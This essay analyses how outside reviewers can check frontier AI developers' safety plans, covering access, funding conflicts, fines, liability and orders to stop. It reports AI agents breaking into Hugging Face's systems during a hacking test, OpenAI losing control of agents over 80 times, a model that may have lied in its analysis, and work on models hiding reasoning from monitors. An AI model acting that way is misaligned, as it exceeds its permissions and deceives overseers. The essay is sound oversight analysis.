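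Developers can admit several reviewers at once, a remedy that needs no new law. In 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories suggest giving several groups the same access that a company's own safety staff have, and urge companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control. If Alder and Birch both examined Oxbow's filter, Birch would take a greater risk by hiding the filter's weakness, because Alder might report it. Oxbow could still choose two friendly reviewers, so this helps most when someone else chooses at least one of them.

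### Agencies and donors have interests too

Officials at a government agency may want to work for Oxbow later, even though the agency doesn't need its fees. Suppose an official thinks that a mild report would raise her chance of a job there by 5 percentage points, and that the job would pay $2 million more than her current one over five years. The mild report is then worth an expected $100,000 to her. CAISI and UK AISI also depend on developers for voluntary access, so they face much the same pressure as METR. An agency that approved Oxbow's framework last year also has a reason to avoid finding that it was weak.

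Officials can also be too strict. If Oxbow's model causes a disaster, the public will blame whoever approved it, but hardly anyone will blame an official who delayed a useful model for six months. Public reviewers may not be neutral either. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing, and the researchers warned that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might begin to collude with the auditors. An agency that assigns and re-checks private verifiers therefore needs somebody to check its work, such as a legislative auditor.

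A donor can have ties to both an auditor and a developer. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* reports a recommended grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo, which was still a nonprofit at the time. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, co-founded it, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of its main backers, was an early investor in Anthropic. None of this shows that anyone tried to influence Apollo's findings, but a similar link between a developer and an auditor would raise questions under AB 1405.

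A donor that worries about AI catastrophes might instead prefer alarming results. If a frightening report raised an evaluator's chance of renewing a $20 million grant by 10 percentage points, exaggeration would be worth an expected $2 million. The danger grows when one donor supplies most of the money. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a single $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI measures progress in AI and doesn't review safety plans, but a reviewer with similar funding would find it hard to publish findings that displeased its main donor.

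California will require each independent verification organization to report every year on the funding sources that bear on its independence, as Mondaq notes. Disclosure helps readers know where to look for bias, but it doesn't reduce a reviewer's dependence on its donors. Grants from several donors, for fixed periods and with no conditions on the findings, would do more to reduce that dependence. Re-checks by people with different funders would also help, because they could catch exaggerated dangers as well as hidden ones.

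## What the reviewer can see and is able to judge

A reviewer with no reason to please anyone can still misjudge a safety plan for lack of evidence, or of the expertise to interpret it. The evidence needed depends on the judgement:

| Judgement | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Is the plan complete and precise? | The published framework |
| Did the company follow it? | Internal records, and interviews with the people who did the work |
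| Does a safeguard work? | Access to the model and the safeguard, with enough computing power to test them |
| Would the plan keep risk acceptably low? | The framework, test results, a standard, and knowledge of how attackers and models behave |
| Is the company still following the plan between reviews? | Continuing presence, or monitoring that the company can't switch off |

Public documents are sometimes enough to reject a plan, as with Oxbow's first filter, but approving one requires more evidence because the reader has to know that the safeguards work as described.

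### Why published documents can't confirm compliance

Two versions of Oxbow could publish identical frameworks and reports, each stating that specialists attacked the filter for a month before release. This is true of one company, but the other gave them only four days. A reviewer who has only the documents, however carefully they read them, must reach the same verdict on both companies, and so will be wrong about one.

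Public evidence can reveal a breach, as it did when xAI released Grok 4 without the report it had promised in its framework. But a company may have breached its plan even if no public evidence shows it. Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Laws against false statements make a company's claims more informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Oxbow complied, and that every compliant company would say so. If 80 percent of non-compliant companies would also say so, Oxbow's claim raises the chance only to 56 percent (1 ÷ 1.8). If fear of penalties cut that share to 20 percent, the claim would raise the chance to 83 percent, but a reader who believed such claims would still be wrong about one in six.

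Internal records can establish whether Oxbow kept its promises, provided the reviewer chooses which records to read. If Oxbow had made 200 checkable promises and broken four, a reviewer who examined 20 at random would have about a 35 percent chance of finding at least one breach. If Oxbow chose the 20, it could leave out all four broken promises. Interviews help the reviewer decide which records to read, because an engineer who remembers a rushed test can point to its log.

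Testing a safeguard requires access to the model. An outsider with an ordinary account can see that Oxbow's chatbot refuses a dangerous request but can't tell whether the model or the filter stopped it. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* includes work arguing that auditors should also look inside the model, because knowing why it behaved well gives more confidence that it will do so again. The techniques for this are still immature, so reviewers with access to a model's internal workings may not be able to interpret them.

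Keeping a reviewer on site mainly helps catch problems sooner. A yearly reviewer might discover the four-day test months after Oxbow released the model. A reviewer working in the building could notice on the fifth day that the specialists had lost their access, while there was still time to restore it.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

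The two organisations reached an agreement on July 29. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out.

The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for data. It also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

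OpenAI didn't pay METR but gave it about $400,000 in computing credits, which the team needed because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would have needed 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all. The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. METR found mistakes in the model's work, expected there were more, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

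OpenAI allowed METR to describe the general terms of the inquiry but could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported that OpenAI had not, except where the text noted a redaction. METR also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

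The team couldn't settle some questions even within the agreed scope. It found no case in which agents had successfully deleted messages or rewritten their transcripts afterwards, but it couldn't rule this out. It estimated that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board.

The scope of the review was a greater limit. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR therefore did neither a compliance review nor an adequacy review. Complete records would not have changed that, because nobody had asked METR to judge OpenAI's plan.

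METR has separately set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, as The Decoder reports. Its access at OpenAI met only part of the list:

| What a thorough investigation needs | What METR had |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
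| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |

The return visits provide the best evidence of how much access matters. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The final collection was more than four times as large and included transcripts from the agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. METR expanded and revised its report significantly after each return. If METR had stopped after the original two days, its report would have been noticeably worse, and readers might not have been able to tell.

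### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedding an evaluator in a company is meant to give them enough time to learn which records to ask for. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would also give evaluators what he called "employee-like access".

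OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as a pilot. Their tasks, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe them, are quite specific:

| Organisation | Task |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
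| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and probably test the systems that monitor its models |
| Transluce | Find gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These four tasks are useful, and several help show whether a safety plan is adequate. If Apollo finds that a model can hide its reasoning from OpenAI's monitors, a plan that relies on those monitors provides less protection than it appears to. But none of the tasks is a general check on whether OpenAI follows its safety framework. An evaluator can work inside a company for months without the authority to ask whether it broke a promise outside the assigned topic.

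OpenAI selected the training run for METR to examine, but METR can set its own priorities within that run and change its searches as it learns more. It can sample versions of the model from different stages of training and read the monitoring records. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI can restrict what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons.

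The rules on talking to employees are much tighter than the word "embedded" suggests. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo can speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

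OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That might work when an engineer has a technical explanation to offer, but it works badly when she wants to report a manager, because asking permission reveals that she has something to report.

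Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. At Oxbow, an engineer might tell an evaluator that attacks said to have lasted a month lasted only four days. If the evaluator can verify this in the access logs, she can publish it without Oxbow's confirmation. If the logs are outside her scope and Oxbow declines to confirm the story, she can report only that it declined and that this limits her conclusions. The rule protects the company from false rumours, but it also means that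 interviews are useful mainly for pointing the evaluator to records she can already get.

The company also has some control over timing. In its principles for outside assessors, published in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense if a report would show attackers how to get past a filter. It makes less sense if the report is about a broken promise, because there may be nothing to fix and a long delay would let the company finish the release. A fixed limit on the delay, with an exception for details that remain dangerous, would meet both concerns.

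An evaluator's contract should also limit the company's power to remove her. If Oxbow can remove her the day after she asks about the filter, she has to consider whether each question will end her work there. Oxbow could keep the right to exclude someone who leaks secrets, but an outside body should hear the case, and the public should learn that Oxbow ended the work early. A short contract weakens even this protection, because a company can get rid of a troublesome evaluator by declining to renew. Apollo's four months cover roughly one interval between major releases.

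Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable organisations, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would not have ordinary employee access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, while it was still negotiating these contracts. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators.

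Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't explain what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once had access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

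OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. OpenAI told KJZZ that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

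Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and the researchers say it never gave them specifics. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, even to a trustworthy evaluator. But the dispute could damage outside review whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

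Written rules would help both sides. Oxbow could list the kinds of information its staff may give an evaluator and promise not to punish anyone for sharing that information in good faith. If Oxbow then accused an employee of sharing too much, someone outside her chain of command could check what she had shared against the list.

### How Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator has legal access to almost everything but relies on the manufacturer's staff to do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has delegated some of this work for decades because it has too few engineers to do it all. It used to appoint individual engineers at each manufacturer, who reported to it directly. Under a newer arrangement, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who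 acted for the FAA. An FAA office of around 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

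Some of Boeing's delegated employees had safety information that the FAA needed. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, although Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four. A House committee reported in 2020 that several delegated employees knew about the result and none had told the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

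Congress changed the system in December 2020 but didn't abolish it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees whom a manufacturer selects, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Those employees can contact FAA specialists directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA has to examine certain new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate the checks on them. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that ending delegation altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

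These reforms haven't removed the pressure entirely. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's new structure gave the delegated employees more independence, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through decisions about pay.

The internal teams promised under the White House Accord resemble Boeing's delegated employees, since the company will pay, promote and manage them. Outside AI evaluators are better protected, but they could still be affected by the FAA's other failure, in which the people judging whether MCAS was safe weren't the people who knew it had changed. If Oxbow lets one evaluator test the model, another read the training records and a third interview engineers, each could do good work without anyone connecting a change in the filter to the need for a new test. Somebody independent of the company has to see all their findings.

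Congress's rule on new features would also suit frontier AI. A government agency could let Oxbow's own auditors check routine matters, such as whether the right executive signed a release, but the agency itself would examine a new kind of safeguard the first time Oxbow relied on one.

### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Leaked test records or a stolen model could help attackers, and Oxbow's training methods could save a competitor months of work. An evaluator who works for several developers might also carry one company's ideas to another without meaning to.

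But these reasons mostly justify withholding information from the public, not from reviewers who have agreed to keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the records for the auditors. Such summaries may be unreliable, though. When METR used AI systems to analyse agents' transcripts, the analyses tended to reflect the agents' viewpoint, and one summary played down plainly malicious behaviour.

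Counting the people who already have access is a rough way to judge whether a refusal is reasonable. If 1,000 Oxbow employees can read the internal messages, letting in six evaluators adds 0.6 percent to the number of people who could leak them. If only ten people can copy the model, adding six is a 60 percent increase. Oxbow would therefore have a weak security argument for withholding its messages, but a strong one for letting evaluators run the model only on Oxbow's computers. Employees' privacy is a separate concern, which Oxbow could address by limiting evaluators to work channels.

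### Who can recruit people able to judge

Boeing's engineers were experts, but several kept quiet about what they knew. A reviewer needs competent people who can report bad news without being penalized.

Compliance review is the easiest kind to staff, because an accounting firm can check a company's records to see whether it kept its promises, with a few technical specialists to explain the logs.

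Judging whether a safety plan is adequate takes different kinds of expertise for different risks. Governments are better placed to judge the risks from biological and nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Specialist nonprofits and firms such as METR and Apollo are probably better placed to judge whether a model could deceive its developers, because they attract researchers who want to work on that problem. However, a review by three people who rely heavily on an AI model to read the evidence leaves little margin for error.

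According to Jefferson Public Radio, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, lists more skills in its guidelines, from cybersecurity to mental health, and urges auditors to examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology. No single organisation is likely to have all these skills. A lead reviewer that hires specialists, or a government agency that delegates the work, needs enough expertise to notice when those doing the work have missed something. Many FAA engineers, for example, didn't know there was anything to ask about MCAS, although the agency had the right to ask.

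Outsiders can check a reviewer's competence by having a second team examine the work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality. If the full report must stay secret, the second team could read it at the company.

### How to tell whether access is sufficient

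Before they start, reviewers can use the two imaginary versions of Oxbow to test whether their access is sufficient. For each promise in the framework, they ask which record would look different if the company had broken it, and whether they can get that record without the company selecting it for them. For the month of attacks, that record is the access log. If Oxbow offers a signed statement that the attacks took place instead of the log, the access is insufficient, however many other documents it provides.

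Another test is whether more access changes the findings. Oxbow could give one team the usual records, and a second team those records plus internal messages and free choice of whom to interview. If, over several reviews, the second team found nothing important that the first had missed, the usual records would probably be enough. If it kept finding broken promises that the first had missed, reviewers would need more than the usual records. METR's return visits tested this by accident and showed that the first set of data had been too small.

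Comparing two teams' findings works only if the second team is competent and employees feel free to talk to it. If employees are afraid to speak openly, both teams could reach the same wrong conclusion. Reviewers should therefore report how many employees approached them privately, how many requests for records the company refused, and which conclusions those refusals affected. If a developer refused 12 of 40 requests, all of them about one safeguard, readers would have reason to be suspicious of that safeguard.

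## What follows when a plan fails review

Suppose a reviewer with full access repeats Oxbow's filter test the day before the company launches a new model. Oxbow's plan requires the filter to block at least 99 dangerous requests in 100, but it blocks only 96. Nobody disputes the result, and the engineers need three weeks to fix the filter. What happens next depends on the powers of the reviewer, or of whoever receives the report:

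| Consequence | Who learns of the result | Can Oxbow still launch on time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private report to the board, as under the White House Accord | Oxbow's directors | Yes, unless the directors object |
| Published opinion, as in some voluntary audits | Customers, insurers and officials | Yes, at some cost to its reputation |
| Refused certificate, as under the first SB 813 | Anyone who asks for the certificate | Yes, but without protection from lawsuits |
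| Fine | Officials, and usually the public | Yes, if it is willing to pay |
| Order to stop | Officials, and usually the public | No |

Only an order to stop takes away Oxbow's choice about whether to launch. The other consequences make launching less attractive, so their effect depends on how much Oxbow would lose by waiting.

### Fines and the cost of waiting

In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. From January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

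In Illinois, the attorney general and the emergency management agency can also see the yearly audit reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These officials could therefore learn of the failed test without a subpoena. But the audits don't start until 2028, and a yearly report might arrive months after the launch.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a demand to reduce a risk. Oxbow wouldn't automatically be in breach if its filter missed the company's own threshold, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce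 systemic risks, not to reach a particular number. But Oxbow would struggle to argue that it had done enough.

By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and it must hear a developer's side before fining it. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, Oxbow would have fixed its filter long before it paid a fine.

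To compare these fines with the cost of waiting, suppose Oxbow has $20 billion in yearly revenue and loses $5 million for each day it waits. Waiting three weeks would cost it $105 million.

| Law or bill | Largest fine for launching with the weak filter | Compared with the cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | About 1 percent |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | About 1 to 3 percent |
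| Federal FRONTIER Act, pending | $21 million, at $1 million a day | 20 percent |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | Nearly six times as much |

Under the two state laws and the federal bill, Oxbow would save money by launching even if it were certain to pay the fine. Under the EU's maximum fine, waiting would be cheaper if Oxbow thought it had more than a 17.5 percent chance of paying it. California could fine Oxbow for several violations, for instance if it also falsely claimed that the filter had passed, but it would take more than 100 violations for the fines to match the cost of waiting.

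Oxbow could more easily make the same filter comply by changing the plan. Before the launch, it could lower its threshold from 99 blocked requests to 95, and then publish the change with a justification within 30 days, as California and New York allow.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

General laws on business conduct may give states more leverage than their AI laws do. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents including its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers harms to a whole community.

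Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but courts can count a great many violations. California courts penalised Johnson & Johnson $1,250 per violation for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld a total of about $302 million.

Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

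To decide the nuisance claim, the court must weigh the potential harm from unsafe testing against the social value of the testing. This is close to an adequacy review, and the judge has no more of an agreed standard than an auditor would, but it happens only after an incident.

### Orders to stop

The European Commission can already restrict sales of a model in the EU, or require its developer to withdraw or recall it. SB 53 gives California no such power. The state's November 2026 report proposes letting officials order an immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous. CalMatters describes this power as one for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it might not cover Oxbow, whose model hasn't gone wrong yet. A shutdown order also works only on copies the developer controls, not on copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

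ARI's blueprint proposes a more detailed emergency power. Named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a model already in use. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

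Oxbow's failed test probably wouldn't meet that standard. It shows that the filter is weaker than promised, but not that anyone is about to use the model to hurt people. Emergency powers are therefore a poor remedy for most failed reviews, which reveal a higher risk but no immediate threat.

ARI's blueprint would instead require each framework to state the conditions for stopping development or release. If someone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to halt until the dispute was resolved. That would stop Oxbow's launch, and the minimum federal standards could prevent Oxbow from simply lowering its threshold. But the blueprint doesn't set a deadline for resolving the dispute. If the examiner had made a mistake, Oxbow would lose $5 million a day while it waited for a correction. A quick appeal to someone outside the examination team would reduce that cost without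 letting Oxbow launch before the dispute was resolved.

Under OpenAI's plan for CAISI evaluations, Oxbow could launch on schedule if it published CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, Oxbow could launch without any findings. Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) She thinks disclosure before release and liability afterwards can work for most risks but are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

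In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a stronger power. He argued that the government should treat frontier models like aircraft and block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards. This fits the company's reason for dropping its own pledge to pause, since a government order would bind its competitors too. Such a power would also make the choice of standard much more important, because a bad standard could keep a useful model off the market or allow a dangerous one onto it.

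### What a certificate does in court

People injured by Oxbow's model could sue the company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. SB 813 went through three versions of how a review would affect such a case:

| Version | Effect of the review | How an injured person could still win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Oxbow avoids liability by proving that its model had a certificate when the injury happened | Prove that the misconduct was intentional |
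| May 2025 | The court presumes that Oxbow took reasonable care | Present evidence that it didn't |
| Enacted law, September 2026 | The court can consider the fact that an audit took place | Prove negligence in the usual way |

The March 2025 rule was technically an affirmative defence, meaning the defendant has to prove the facts that excuse it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said the rule would give "near total immunity", because a company could easily prove it had a certificate, while intentional misconduct would be very hard to prove. The law firm Pillsbury called the defence a "certification shield" and told companies that a certificate could be a strategic asset.

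The shield would also have covered businesses that used the model. The committee gave the example of a company that puts certified software in its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the developer. A business would also have had a reason not to investigate a certified product, because its findings might help prove that a later injury was intentional.

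The enacted law is much weaker. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear, though the wording suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. According to the text published by CalMatters, the audit must follow a standard identified under the law, and the law rules out liability based solely on a failure to meet such a standard. Senator Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on January 1, but the agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers, so the provision may have little practical effect before then.

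An audit could also hurt Oxbow in court. If the auditor's report recorded that the filter blocked only 96 requests and Oxbow launched anyway, an injured person could use the report to argue that Oxbow knew about the danger. A company worried about this might fix everything it could before letting the auditor in, which would be good for the public, or it might avoid an optional audit, which would leave the faults undiscovered.

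Verifiers also want protection from liability. ARI would consider limiting it while government examiners check the same risks, to help a new market start. It would reduce that protection once the public relied mainly on the verifiers' work. Otherwise, a verifier could carelessly miss Oxbow's weak filter and owe the victims nothing.

### Does protection attract developers or make them careless?

A liability shield gives developers a strong reason to enter an optional scheme. Suppose Oxbow has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an accident that courts would make it pay $1 billion for, so its expected liability is $20 million a year. A better filter would cost $8 million a year and halve the risk. Without the shield, Oxbow would buy the filter because it saves $10 million in expected damages, and its total expected cost would be $18 million.

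If a certificate blocked every lawsuit, Oxbow would pay up to $18 million a year for one, so supporters of legal protection are right that it would draw companies into review. But once Oxbow had the certificate, the better filter would no longer save it anything in damages. Oxbow would buy the filter only if the verifier required it, and a verifier that wanted to keep Oxbow as a client might not require it.

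A presumption that victims can rebut does less damage. If Oxbow had turned down an affordable filter, a victim could use that decision as evidence of carelessness, so Oxbow would still have a reason to buy it. The certificate would be most useful to a company that had taken care.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, told the Senate committee that courts already consider whether a company followed sensible industry standards. They argued that a company could already cite its compliance with a good standard in its defence, so a legal shield would mainly help companies certified under bad ones. This is largely right, but a shield would also offer certainty to careful developers, who may still fear an expensive trial and a jury that misunderstands the technology.

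The United States has offered a similar bargain since 2002 under the SAFETY Act, which lets companies that sell anti-terrorism products and services apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection from lawsuits that follow an attack. Companies have applied voluntarily, which supports the claim that protection attracts them. But after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the venue's owner, MGM Resorts, claimed protection because its security contractor had a certification. MGM later settled with the victims for up to $800 million, so no court decided whether the claim was valid. The case suggests that companies may try to extend their protection well beyond the product that officials reviewed.

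Lawsuits give companies less incentive to take care when the harm would be catastrophic. If Oxbow were worth $50 billion and caused $500 billion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth of the cost. Much of the incentive that matters most is therefore already missing, so a liability shield would remove less of it. That strengthens the case for powers to stop a release, since the threat of damages isn't a sufficient deterrent by itself.

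Protection is also unnecessary if the law makes review mandatory, because nobody has to persuade Oxbow to take part. So ARI's blueprint gives developers no immunity or presumption of care for passing, and OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors" in its plan. Khan points out that OpenAI doesn't specify whether following the rules would still count as evidence of care. Letting a court consider compliance as evidence, as SB 813 does, seems a sensible compromise.

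### Whether the reviewer should also punish

A company will find it harder to ignore a reviewer who can fine it, but it may tell that reviewer less. Oxbow's engineers might tell an adviser that the filter had also failed two earlier tests. If the adviser could fine the company, Oxbow's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer.

Other developers might conclude from California's lawsuit against OpenAI that they should publish less. Associated Press reports that Attorney General Bonta cites a research report OpenAI published, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint as reported by IBTimes UK. OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing that figure, because Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company in October.

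The FAA, the US aviation regulator, faced this problem in 1975 when it set up a system for reporting hazards. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead and removing the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports since then.

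A pilot who reports a near miss has usually finished the flight, though, while Oxbow may want to launch the unsafe product tomorrow. Confidentiality that encourages Oxbow to admit the failed test shouldn't also let it launch the product.

Reviewers who can't impose sanctions can still have influence if someone is required to answer them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to any addressed to it. Congress has also barred the board's reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so that investigators don't become witnesses for either side. But a required response doesn't guarantee action. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the board recommended reducing flammable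 vapour in aircraft tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration didn't issue a rule requiring this until 2008.

The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant largely ignored warnings from the industry's reviewers until the government shut the plant. If a reviewer of AI safety plans cannot impose sanctions, it therefore needs to be able to turn to someone who can.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would have received the verifiers' findings and referred possible violations to the US attorney general. Separating the two offices wouldn't by itself make companies more candid, because Oxbow would know that anything it told CAISI might reach a prosecutor. The law would also have to specify which information CAISI could pass on.

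ARI would have the government both examine and punish developers. But when developers report on automated AI research, they wouldn't be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, or for an honest filing error they corrected themselves. A similar rule could apply to failed safeguards. If Oxbow promptly reported the 96 percent result and postponed the launch, it would not be fined. If it launched anyway, the reviewer would have to refer the case within a day to an official who could stop the release. If Oxbow hid the result and a reviewer discovered it later, the fine should exceed what Oxbow gained by launching on time.

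## How each design treats smaller firms

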